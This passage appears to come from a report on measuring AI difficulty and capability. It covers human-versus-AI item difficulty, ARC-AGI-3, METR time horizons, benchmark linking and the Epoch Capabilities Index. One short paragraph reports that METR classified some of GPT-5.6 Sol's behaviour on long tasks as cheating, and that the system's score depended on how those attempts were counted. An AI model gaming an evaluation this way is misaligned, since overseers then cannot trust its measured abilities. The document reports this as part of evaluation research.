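The average over all four exams was 0.28. GPT-5 (0.34) did worse than the older GPT-4.1 (0.44). Asking each system to imagine weak, average and strong students, and averaging its predictions, raised the overall figure to 0.35.

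The stronger systems rated too many questions as easy. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found the same tendency in GPT 5.4 on a large reading and writing test. Items also look too easy when researchers use systems as stand-ins for students and calculate difficulties from the systems' answers. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that ten systems consistently made the 1,031 items of a Brazilian exam look too easy. According to the same paper, such stand-ins can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, though how much varies widely between subjects and tests. They are worse at reproducing the actual difficulty values. In one case the typical error was 1.9 units on items whose difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2.

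A system that poorly predicts which questions students find hard may still struggle with the same questions itself. Similarly, a teacher may solve every question on an exam and still misjudge which ones the class will fail. Li and colleagues therefore also had the systems answer the questions, and fitted a Rasch model to the results. These difficulties agreed with the students' even less than the systems' predictions did. Many questions that were hard for students were trivial for the systems. The estimates must be noisy, though, because they come from only about 20 systems.

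Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated Rasch difficulties for questions in six benchmarks, using public leaderboard results from more than 4,000 systems on each. They compared these estimates with human-based difficulty labels, including school grade, experts' ratings, answer length and the number of reasoning steps in a solution. Most correlations were weak or negative, and the same label could track Rasch difficulty on one benchmark but not on another.

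| Label | Correlation on one benchmark | Correlation on another |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reasoning steps | 0.49 (GSM8K, school word problems) | −0.08 (MATH, competition problems) |
| Length of the answer | 0.56 (MATH) | −0.28 (MMLU-Pro) |

Kordi and colleagues conclude that the tasks language models find hard differ from those people consider hard. Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that labels such as grade level and answer length predict model failures poorly. None of these labels records how many people failed an item. A question's grade level mainly reflects when schools teach the topic, and a long answer can be easy to write, so the labels might predict human failures poorly too. Tuck and Verma's comparison is more informative because it uses the results of real players, and it found a modest positive relationship.

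### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 abstract games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game, while leading AI systems scored under 1%.

The two figures are not directly comparable. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 participants, each of whom tried only some of the games. François Chollet, who started the benchmark series, wrote in an online comment that ten people saw each game and between two and eight of them finished it. So every game was solvable, but a typical person could not finish them all. The score for AI systems also depends on how many actions they need compared with people. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on this measure, which was still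 far above the systems of March 2026.

The gap narrowed within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup in September. By November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Much of the remaining difficulty came from the setup. In the standard setup, a system carries forward only the notes it saves. When ARC Prize used a setup that preserved GPT-6 Astra's hidden reasoning between moves, the system's best score rose to 99.9%, and one version of it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. OpenAI had seen a similar effect with the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after the company turned on two settings, one of which retained its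 reasoning.

In March, these games were easy for people and hard for the AI systems of that month when tested in a particular way. By September that description was out of date, although the games had not changed. Any finding of differential functioning between people and AI needs to state which systems were tested and how, because the AI group changes every few months.

### When human difficulty predicts AI failure

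Despite these mismatches, questions that people find hard are often hard for AI systems too. In a 2024 *Nature* study of earlier language models, Lexin Zhou and colleagues found that the models failed more often on items that people expected to be harder, but found no range of easy items on which the models were free of errors.

A Dutch word puzzle gives more recent evidence. For *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote 200 test items, each with three clues to a single word. One item describes a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession, and the answer is "advocaat". Three native speakers attempted each item.

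| People who solved the item | Number of items | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 43 | 21.3% | 31.8% | 72.5% |
| 1 of 3 | 47 | 33.3% | 45.4% | 90.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 53 | 41.5% | 62.6% | 93.4% |
| 3 of 3 | 57 | 55.8% | 78.1% | 95.3% |

All three systems do better on items that more people solved. From the top row to the bottom, GPT-4o gains 46 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Sol gains only 23, but Sol is close to the ceiling and has less room to improve. The smaller gain therefore doesn't show that human difficulty matters less to Sol. The odds of a correct answer increase by a factor of about 7.7 for both systems, so the difference in difficulty between the two groups of items is about 2 logits for each, even though Sol is much better at every level.

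Part of the reason may be that the systems learn from text that people write, so words that few people use are also rare in the training data. The answer's frequency in Dutch newspapers correlated with success for both systems (0.45) and people (0.34). Some of the Spelling Bee results fit this explanation less well, since "data" is a common word.

The human results help predict which items Sol is more likely to fail. The 43 items that none of the three people solved make up about a fifth of the test but account for about half of Sol's failures. The results are less useful for predicting any one answer, because Sol still solves most of those 43 items and fails about one in twenty of the items that all three people solved.

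Human difficulty is therefore most likely to predict AI failure when the items share a type and format, and when the difficulty labels come from people's actual results. The system also has to fail on enough items for a pattern to show. Human difficulty is a poor guide across different types of task, or when the system fails because it misreads an image, mishandles individual letters or loses track of earlier work.

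A tester who has only human results for a new set of items can partly correct for this by running the system on a small sample of each type to see how hard that type is for it. The human results can then help to order the items within each type by difficulty. Results from other AI systems, if available, are often a better guide. In Wang and colleagues' study, the systems' results agreed across model families as well as within them. Kordi and colleagues also tested their difficulty estimates on the Qwen3 models, which they had not used for calibration, and found that accuracy fell steadily as estimated difficulty rose.

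## Can the time a person needs serve as a scale of difficulty?

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people. It expresses an AI system's ability as a *time horizon*, the time people need for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of solving. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it is unclear what benchmark scores mean for real-world work. An hour of work is easier to picture than a logit. But the scale is only useful if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems.

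### How METR calculates a time horizon

In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its test, with 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and none takes more than 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
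2. Each AI system attempts each task several times, usually with the same instructions and tools as the people. A program scores every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. For each system, METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve in the third step has this formula:

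log-odds of success = slope × (ln(time horizon) − ln(human time))

We can also write it without logarithms:

odds of success = (time horizon ÷ human time)^slope

The next table applies it to a system with a two-hour time horizon and a slope of 0.6, about the slope that METR's results imply for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 4.0 | 80% |
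| 30 minutes | 2.3 | 70% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.44 | 30% |
| 20 hours | 0.25 | 20% |

This system's 80% time horizon is 12 minutes, a tenth of its 50% time horizon. Both figures refer to the time people need for a task, not the time the system spends on it. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

### A Rasch model with measured difficulties

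If every system has the same slope, this is a Rasch model. A system's ability is the slope times the logarithm of its time horizon, and a task's difficulty is the slope times the logarithm of its human time. Rasch estimated difficulties from the pattern of right and wrong answers, while METR gets them by timing people.

METR's standard method gives each system its own slope, so two systems' curves can cross, with one system ahead on short tasks and behind on long ones. Alexander Barry compared several versions of the formula for METR in March 2026 and found that a single shared slope best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

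Using human times solves two of the problems with reference systems. METR fits each system separately, so adding a stronger system doesn't shift the time horizons of the others. A task that every system fails also still has a definite place on the scale. But the scale still depends on a reference group, which is now the people METR timed. If they had all worked twice as fast, every time horizon would be half as long with no change in the AI systems.

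Human time also can't fully describe the difficulty of an individual task. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR had estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, so its predicted chance of success on each of these tasks was close to one half. If its chance were one half on each of six independent attempts, it would succeed every time or fail every time on only about 3% of tasks. Some two-hour tasks are therefore much harder than others for GPT-5, and the time horizon describes an average over the easier and harder ones.

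### What the human times leave out

METR bases a task's length only on the attempts that succeed. Suppose four people all finish one task in three hours, while on another task two people finish in three hours and two give up. Both tasks get a length of three hours, although the second is harder for people.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that METR relies on an expert's estimate for the length of 29% of the 228 tasks, because these have no usable human time. The share is much higher among long tasks. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

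Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. If his figure for individual attempts is right, averaging four successful attempts would reduce the factor of three to about 1.6. The errors matter most for the longest tasks. Some tasks may rank among the longest only because someone overestimated them, so the longest estimates are probably too high on average. Correcting for this might lower the time horizons of the strongest systems by about 30%, but Barry can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

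Taking failed attempts into account has the opposite effect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous forum author ErnestScribbler (2026), finds that it raises time horizons by 28–47%. Their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, as we would expect if most errors affect short and long tasks alike. If every human time is 30% too high, every time horizon is also 30% too high, but the ratio between two time horizons stays the same.

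An error that grows with task length would not cancel in this way. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but did not have the data to check this. The standard behind the time horizons may also differ between subjects, because METR's software engineers had more experience than its machine learning and cybersecurity specialists.

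METR says its times probably overstate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job, where the expert already knows the project. It compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

### From 3 minutes to 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that multiplying the human time by ten always adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the results of 26 AI systems. They kept a single shared slope but let difficulty follow a smooth curve, instead of a straight line, in the logarithm of human time. In the fuller of their two models, each task can also be harder or easier for AI systems than expected from its human time.

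The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range, but between 2 and 30 minutes it is nearly flat. On average, a 30-minute task in METR's suite is only slightly harder for AI systems than a 3-minute one. To see how this affects time horizons, suppose that tasks of 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours have difficulties of 0, 0.4 and 2.4 logits, and that three systems have abilities equal to those three values.

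| System | Time horizon | Chance on a 3-minute task | Chance on a 30-minute task | Chance on a 5-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 minutes | 50% | 40% | 8% |
| B | 30 minutes | 60% | 50% | 12% |
| C | 5 hours | 92% | 88% | 50% |

B's time horizon is ten times A's, and C's is ten times B's. METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so the two steps look the same size. But on each of these tasks, B beats A by at most 10 percentage points, while C beats B by at least 32.

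Nguyen and Fithian distinguish two properties that a difficulty scale based on human time needs. It is predictive if human time predicts which tasks a system will solve, and comparable if equal ratios of human time correspond to equal steps in difficulty. On METR's software tasks, human time predicts success well overall but poorly for tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes. Because of this unevenness, the scale also lacks comparability.

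To check that the bend was not an accident of the fit, the researchers left out whole families of related tasks and predicted the results on them. Both of their models predicted better than a straight line with a shared slope on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest systems, the straight and curved models gave nearly the same predictions, so the flat stretch mainly affects how we interpret past progress.

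The researchers also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's published time horizons with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. The time horizons from the researchers' own model matched METR's less closely. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

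### Difficulty estimated from AI results

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates each task's difficulty from AI systems' results, without using human times. It fits a two-parameter model to the results of many systems on METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks. For METR's tasks, a straight-line relationship with these difficulties accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to a task about 2.26 times as long.

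This is strong evidence that the METR tasks that are hard for people are generally hard for AI systems too, but it is weaker evidence about any one part of the range. Human times in the suite run from about a second to more than 20 hours, and separating the tasks that take seconds from those that take hours is enough to produce a high R². The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes appeared in an expanded version of the same suite.

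Liu and colleagues want to use the line to estimate human times for other benchmarks without timing anyone. They give a theoretical reason for expecting a straight line:

- Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so if capability grows exponentially over the years, ability rises in a straight line.
- METR found that time horizons grow exponentially, so their logarithm also rises in a straight line.
- If both rise in a straight line over time, each is a straight-line function of the other.

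The first step is an assumption, and the second comes from METR. The measured fit supports the straight line better than this argument does. The reasoning also affects one of the paper's main results, that time horizons double about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven. Once a straight line converts ability into the logarithm of time, any steady rise in ability becomes exponential growth in time horizons. Each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to a rise of 0.85 in ability. The AI results show how fast ability rose, but the conversion to hours comes from METR's own human times, so the agreement with METR's estimate is less independent than Liu and colleagues suggest.

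Applying the line to other benchmarks is a harder test. On SWE-bench Verified, the predicted times rose with the four broad time categories assigned by human annotators, and matched them better than guesses by two leading language models did. On Cybench, a set of competition hacking challenges, the R² was only 0.45, although 92.3% of the predicted times were between half and double the recorded human time. Cybench records how long the first competitor to solve each challenge took, while METR averages over several people, so the two times do not measure quite the same thing.

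The researchers also removed every Cybench challenge that no system had solved, because the method can't reliably estimate difficulty from such results. This removed the cases that could have contradicted the line most clearly. A challenge that people solve in ten minutes but every AI system fails would be strong evidence against using human time as a scale. We can't tell how many such challenges were removed, or whether including them would have raised or lowered the R². The method has most trouble with tasks that current systems can't do, which are the ones that matter most for forecasting.

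The benchmarks also have few systems in common. GPT-4o is the only system with results on both METR's tasks and Cybench. No system has results on both METR's tasks and GDPval, a benchmark of work from 44 occupations, so those two are connected only through results on other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues removed half of the results at random and got nearly the same order of difficulty, which shows that the estimates are stable but not that one line fits every benchmark.

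The estimates from *BRIDGE* and METR differ greatly for at least one system, Claude Opus 4.5, the best that *BRIDGE* covers. *BRIDGE* gives it a time horizon of about two hours, while METR's estimate in January 2026 was 5.3 hours, with an interval from 2.8 to 12.2 hours. Part of the gap may come from differences in agent software and settings, because the *BRIDGE* figure for this system relies on results from SWE-bench Verified.

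### Where human time is a poor guide

METR's suite consists mostly of well-specified technical work that a program can score. On other kinds of work, the time a person needs can be much less informative about whether an AI will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian recount that METR tried its method on video understanding in 2025 and found a low correlation between human time and AI success. They also cite *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), in which Mertens and colleagues found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

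When the time a person needs is a poor predictor of a system's success, time horizons become unstable as well as inaccurate. With a slope of 0.6, multiplying a system's odds of success by about 1.5 doubles its time horizon. With a slope of 0.1, the same small improvement multiplies the time horizon by 64, which would raise a horizon of 15 minutes to 16 hours.

Tasks can have a common order of difficulty for AI systems even if that order is only weakly linked to the time humans need. The order may depend on something else, as with the mixed set of mazes, arithmetic and other puzzles in the previous section. Human time was a better guide within a single type of puzzle, and it probably works fairly well on METR's suite partly because the tasks resemble one another.

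METR warns against applying its numbers to other kinds of work. It found similar exponential trends in other domains but at different levels, and it expects time horizons on economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The agents it tested also did worse on messier tasks, and their success rates fell substantially when scoring covered the overall quality of the work instead of only automatic checks.

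Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimated METR time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the METR estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap could come from extrapolation, because Naam derived the estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall AI score that correlates with METR's time horizons. But gaps this large are a good reason not to treat a time horizon on METR's suite as the length of job someone can hand to an AI system at work.

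### Running out of long tasks

The scale also has an upper limit, because METR needs tasks that the best systems still fail. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period up to February, described version 1.1 as "nearly saturated" within weeks of its release. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

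The next table gives time horizons with their 95% intervals. The first five rows come from METR's January release. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent systems' time horizons by up to 20%. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| System | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
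|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |

The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than twice the length of the longest task. To find where a curve crosses 50%, METR needs both tasks the system usually completes and tasks it usually fails. With a slope of 0.6, a system with a time horizon of 16 hours would still succeed on about 41% of 30-hour tasks. The suite would contain no tasks on which the system does much worse, so the estimate would depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

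Barry demonstrates this by changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The system's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record. In the real data, the system sometimes fails very easy tasks, and METR's formula can fit those failures only with a shallower curve, which falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the time horizon is shorter.

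A few tasks can also make a large difference near the limit. When Barry left out the public tasks, roughly 15% of the total, most time horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to about seven hours. The drop was almost entirely due to the model's high scores on a handful of research engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are probably legitimate.

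The mix of tasks matters for weaker systems too. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, even though it had measured all of them in human time.

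Scoring rules caused an even larger swing in June 2026. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR classified some of the system's behaviour as cheating. The time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The second figure is far outside the suite's range, so the suite can't have measured it.

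METR published an expanded test on November 20, 2026. The update adds tasks with much longer estimated human times and some that are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities relevant to AI research as also "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in *The Information* that recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

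The same systems did badly on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An expert may need only minutes to judge an argument, so such a task could look easy on a scale of human time.

Longer tasks bring back the problem of estimated times. To time four people on one 40-hour task, METR would have to pay for about 160 hours of expert work, and more if some of them failed. It could ask experts to guess instead, as it did for most of the longest tasks in version 1.1, but then the longest times on the scale would not be measured. The method in *BRIDGE* could replace some of the experts' work, but only for tasks that at least one system already solves.

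## Can different benchmarks be joined on one scale?

When AI systems become too good for a benchmark, researchers replace it with a harder one, and scores on the two aren't directly comparable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. The early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more able. The reasoning systems o1 and o3 would both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense. Comparing GPT-2 with o3 therefore takes several benchmarks of increasing difficulty, all on one scale. Putting tests on one scale is called linking, and it works only if the tests share some items or test-takers.

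### Shared items and shared systems

Suppose a tester calibrates one test on systems from 2024 and a newer test on systems from 2026. Each calibration has its own zero, but four items appear in both tests.

| Shared item | Difficulty in 2024 | Difficulty in 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −1.3 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| D | 0.9 | −1.6 | 2.5 |

If the Rasch model holds, all the differences should be equal apart from estimation error. The differences for items A, B and C are all about 1.5, so adding 1.5 to every ability and difficulty from 2026 puts them on the 2024 scale. Item D became one logit easier relative to the other three, perhaps because its answer leaked into the newer systems' training data. If the tester keeps D, the average difference is 1.75, and every 2026 system looks 0.25 logits more able than it is. Dropping D corrects this,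 but a leak that affected all four items equally would not show up in the table.

If the tests have no items in common, we can link their scales by having some systems take both. If a system has an ability of 0.8 logits on one scale and −0.4 on the other, the estimated shift between the scales is 1.2 logits. One system is not enough to estimate the shift precisely. With 30 items per test, each ability has a standard error of about 0.4 logits, so the shift has a standard error of √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57. Averaging the shift over ten systems would reduce this to about 0.18 if their errors were independent.

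Errors also build up when old and new tests are connected only through the tests in between. Take six benchmarks, each linked to the next with a standard error of 0.2 logits. If the errors of the five links are independent, the standard error from the first benchmark to the last is

√(5 × 0.2²) = 0.45

The 95% interval then extends almost 0.9 logits in each direction. A shared bias is worse than random error because it adds up across the links, while random errors partly cancel. If leaked answers make each of the five links 0.1 logits too high, the last benchmark ends up 0.5 logits too high, however many systems the tester uses for each link.

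### 38 benchmarks on one scale

Ho and colleagues, who work at the research organization Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, linked 38 benchmarks through shared systems. They treat a whole benchmark as if it were one item with a fractional score:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

This is the two-parameter model again, with an average score in place of the chance of solving one item. The slope depends on how widely the items vary in difficulty. If they range from trivial to nearly impossible, a system solves only a few more of them with each increase in ability, so the slope is shallow.

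The researchers used average scores because results for individual items are unavailable for many benchmarks. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the fit without adding information.

The data consist of 1,324 scores from 179 systems, about a fifth of the 6,802 that a full table would contain. Ho and colleagues left out systems with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because these do little to connect the rest of the data. They then chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the known scores at once, with a small penalty on extreme values. Two benchmarks can therefore be linked through many chains of shared systems rather than only one.

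As with any such model, the scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so the researchers set both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts that they score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande.

A number like 2.65 means little by itself, so the researchers compared the abilities with METR's time horizons. A straight line related ability to the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85:

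time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

The next table compares this formula with the estimates that METR published in January 2026, after the paper came out.

| System | Ability | Time horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 1 hour |
| o3 | 2.51 | 1.8 hours | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 3.6 hours |

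The match is good, but both measures rise with almost every generation of systems, so a high R² is likely even if they measure somewhat different things. Scores on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond alone gave an R² of 0.75.

The single scale also reproduces most benchmark scores fairly well. The average R² was 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 for those with more than 25. But Claude systems tended to score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini systems scored higher than predicted on GeoBench.

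### Why the newest benchmarks look too hard

Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few systems do well on these at first, so most results lie on the flat part of the curve and are little help in estimating how far away the steep part is.

Suppose the best result on a new benchmark is 2%, from a system with an ability of 2.65. Three quite different benchmarks would all fit this result:

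| Slope of the benchmark | Difficulty implied by a score of 2% | Years until leading systems reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The last column assumes that leading systems gain 0.55 units of ability per year, the rate Ho and colleagues measured. With only near-zero scores, we can't tell whether the benchmark will last two years or seven. Its estimated difficulty may drop sharply once a system starts to solve it, although the questions stay the same.

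### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies this approach to new results in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150:

index = 130 + 20 × (ability − ability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (ability of GPT-5 − ability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

The original paper gives those two systems abilities of 1.81 and 2.65. With these values, the formula converts GPT-4's ability of 1.60 to 125 and o3's 2.51 to 146.7. These are close to the 125.8 and 146.8 in Epoch AI's list of scores up to December 2025.

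The two anchor systems have no uncertainty, because every other system's interval describes its position relative to them. An error in an anchor's estimated ability still matters, since it changes the scale's unit. If new results reduced the estimated gap between the anchors by 10%, a system at 170 would move to about 174 with no new results of its own. Epoch AI notes that values can shift slightly in this way whenever it refits the data.

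The intervals tend to be wide for systems far below the anchors. In the December 2025 list, the interval was 3 points wide for GPT-5.1, 18 for GPT-4 and 35 for LLaMA-7B, a small system from early 2023. Distance from the anchors is probably only part of the reason, because the systems also differ in how many informative scores they have.

In 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version, which estimates a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and slope. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says one purpose of the change was to produce better-justified uncertainty estimates. The published score is the average of the plausible values, with an interval that covers the middle 90%. According to Epoch AI, a system qualifies for a score if at least four of its normalized scores lie between 10% and 90%, so perfect scores on easy tests are not enough.

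The new version has trouble with perfect scores, as expected with a logit scale. Its formula for random variation can't produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes these scores to 0.1% and 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) draws attention to this choice. It could matter because, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a system with an expected score of 99.9% is 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while one with an expected score of 99% is only 22 points above it.

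Which of two benchmarks on the index is harder can also depend on the model's ability. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

| System's index score | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
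| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for the weakest of these systems and easier for the strongest. A system has to gain about 13 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 points to do the same on WeirdML.

### Leading scores and the reported acceleration

*The Epoch Brief* reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, according to the same publication (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), which was above the trend for reasoning systems before GPT-6 Astra.

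*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an earlier comparison by Lee, put Fable 5.1 at 164. The score has since risen by two points, possibly because of new results or a refit. That rise is as large as GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in Lee's comparison, so a comparison of two systems should use scores from the same version of the index.

Lee also reports separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, which Epoch AI scales to the same level as the general one. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored lower than GPT-6 Astra overall but higher in software engineering, at 167.

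Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has risen 90% faster since April 2024. Ho and colleagues had found nearly the same acceleration on their original scale, where growth went from 0.35 to 0.69 units per year. The timing roughly matches the rise of reasoning systems, although the estimated start is a few months before OpenAI released o1-preview.

The statistical evidence for a sudden change is weaker than these numbers suggest. When Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study. METR's time horizons also grew faster from 2024, which provides some separate support, though Epoch AI puts that increase at 40% and dates it to October. Together, the two series make some acceleration likely, but its size and date remain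 uncertain.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from public and internal benchmarks for its system cards, the reports it publishes with new systems. In the April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, it fitted a trend line with a bend in it to check whether its own systems had begun to improve faster.

| Position of the bend | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
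|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are only two months apart, so the larger estimate depends almost entirely on one system. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend, while the next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was about one point above it. Anthropic did not intend Opus 4.7 to be its strongest system, so its score neither confirms nor rules out faster progress at the frontier.

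Anthropic's scores look like Epoch AI's but are not comparable with them. GPT-6 Astra's scores in mathematics and software engineering differ by six points even though Epoch AI puts both on the same scale, so a different mix of benchmarks can change a system's score by several points. Outsiders can't check how much Anthropic's internal benchmarks affect its results without access to those benchmarks. They could estimate a conversion between the two sets of scores from systems that have both, but it might not hold for a new system with different strengths.

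### One ability or four

It is harder to place people and AI systems on the same scale with a single number. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but score close to chance on GPQA, whereas many AI systems do the opposite. No single ability can produce both results, so the four-skill version of the index mentioned earlier includes nine levels of human test-taker, from an average person to committees of experts.

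The four skills are abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The model predicted held-back scores far better with four abilities per test-taker than with one. By late August 2026, the leading systems were above all the human levels in scientific knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, the best system scored 95%, compared with 81% for experts in the relevant field. The experts were still ahead in abstract reasoning, but these results predate GPT-6 Astra's strong performance on ARC-AGI-3 in September.

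The exact positions are less certain, because only 6% of the table's cells have scores. At first, repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of skills. The results were consistent only after the developers assumed that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at every skill, with similar rules for the other human levels, and that new releases in a family of systems tend to improve on older ones.

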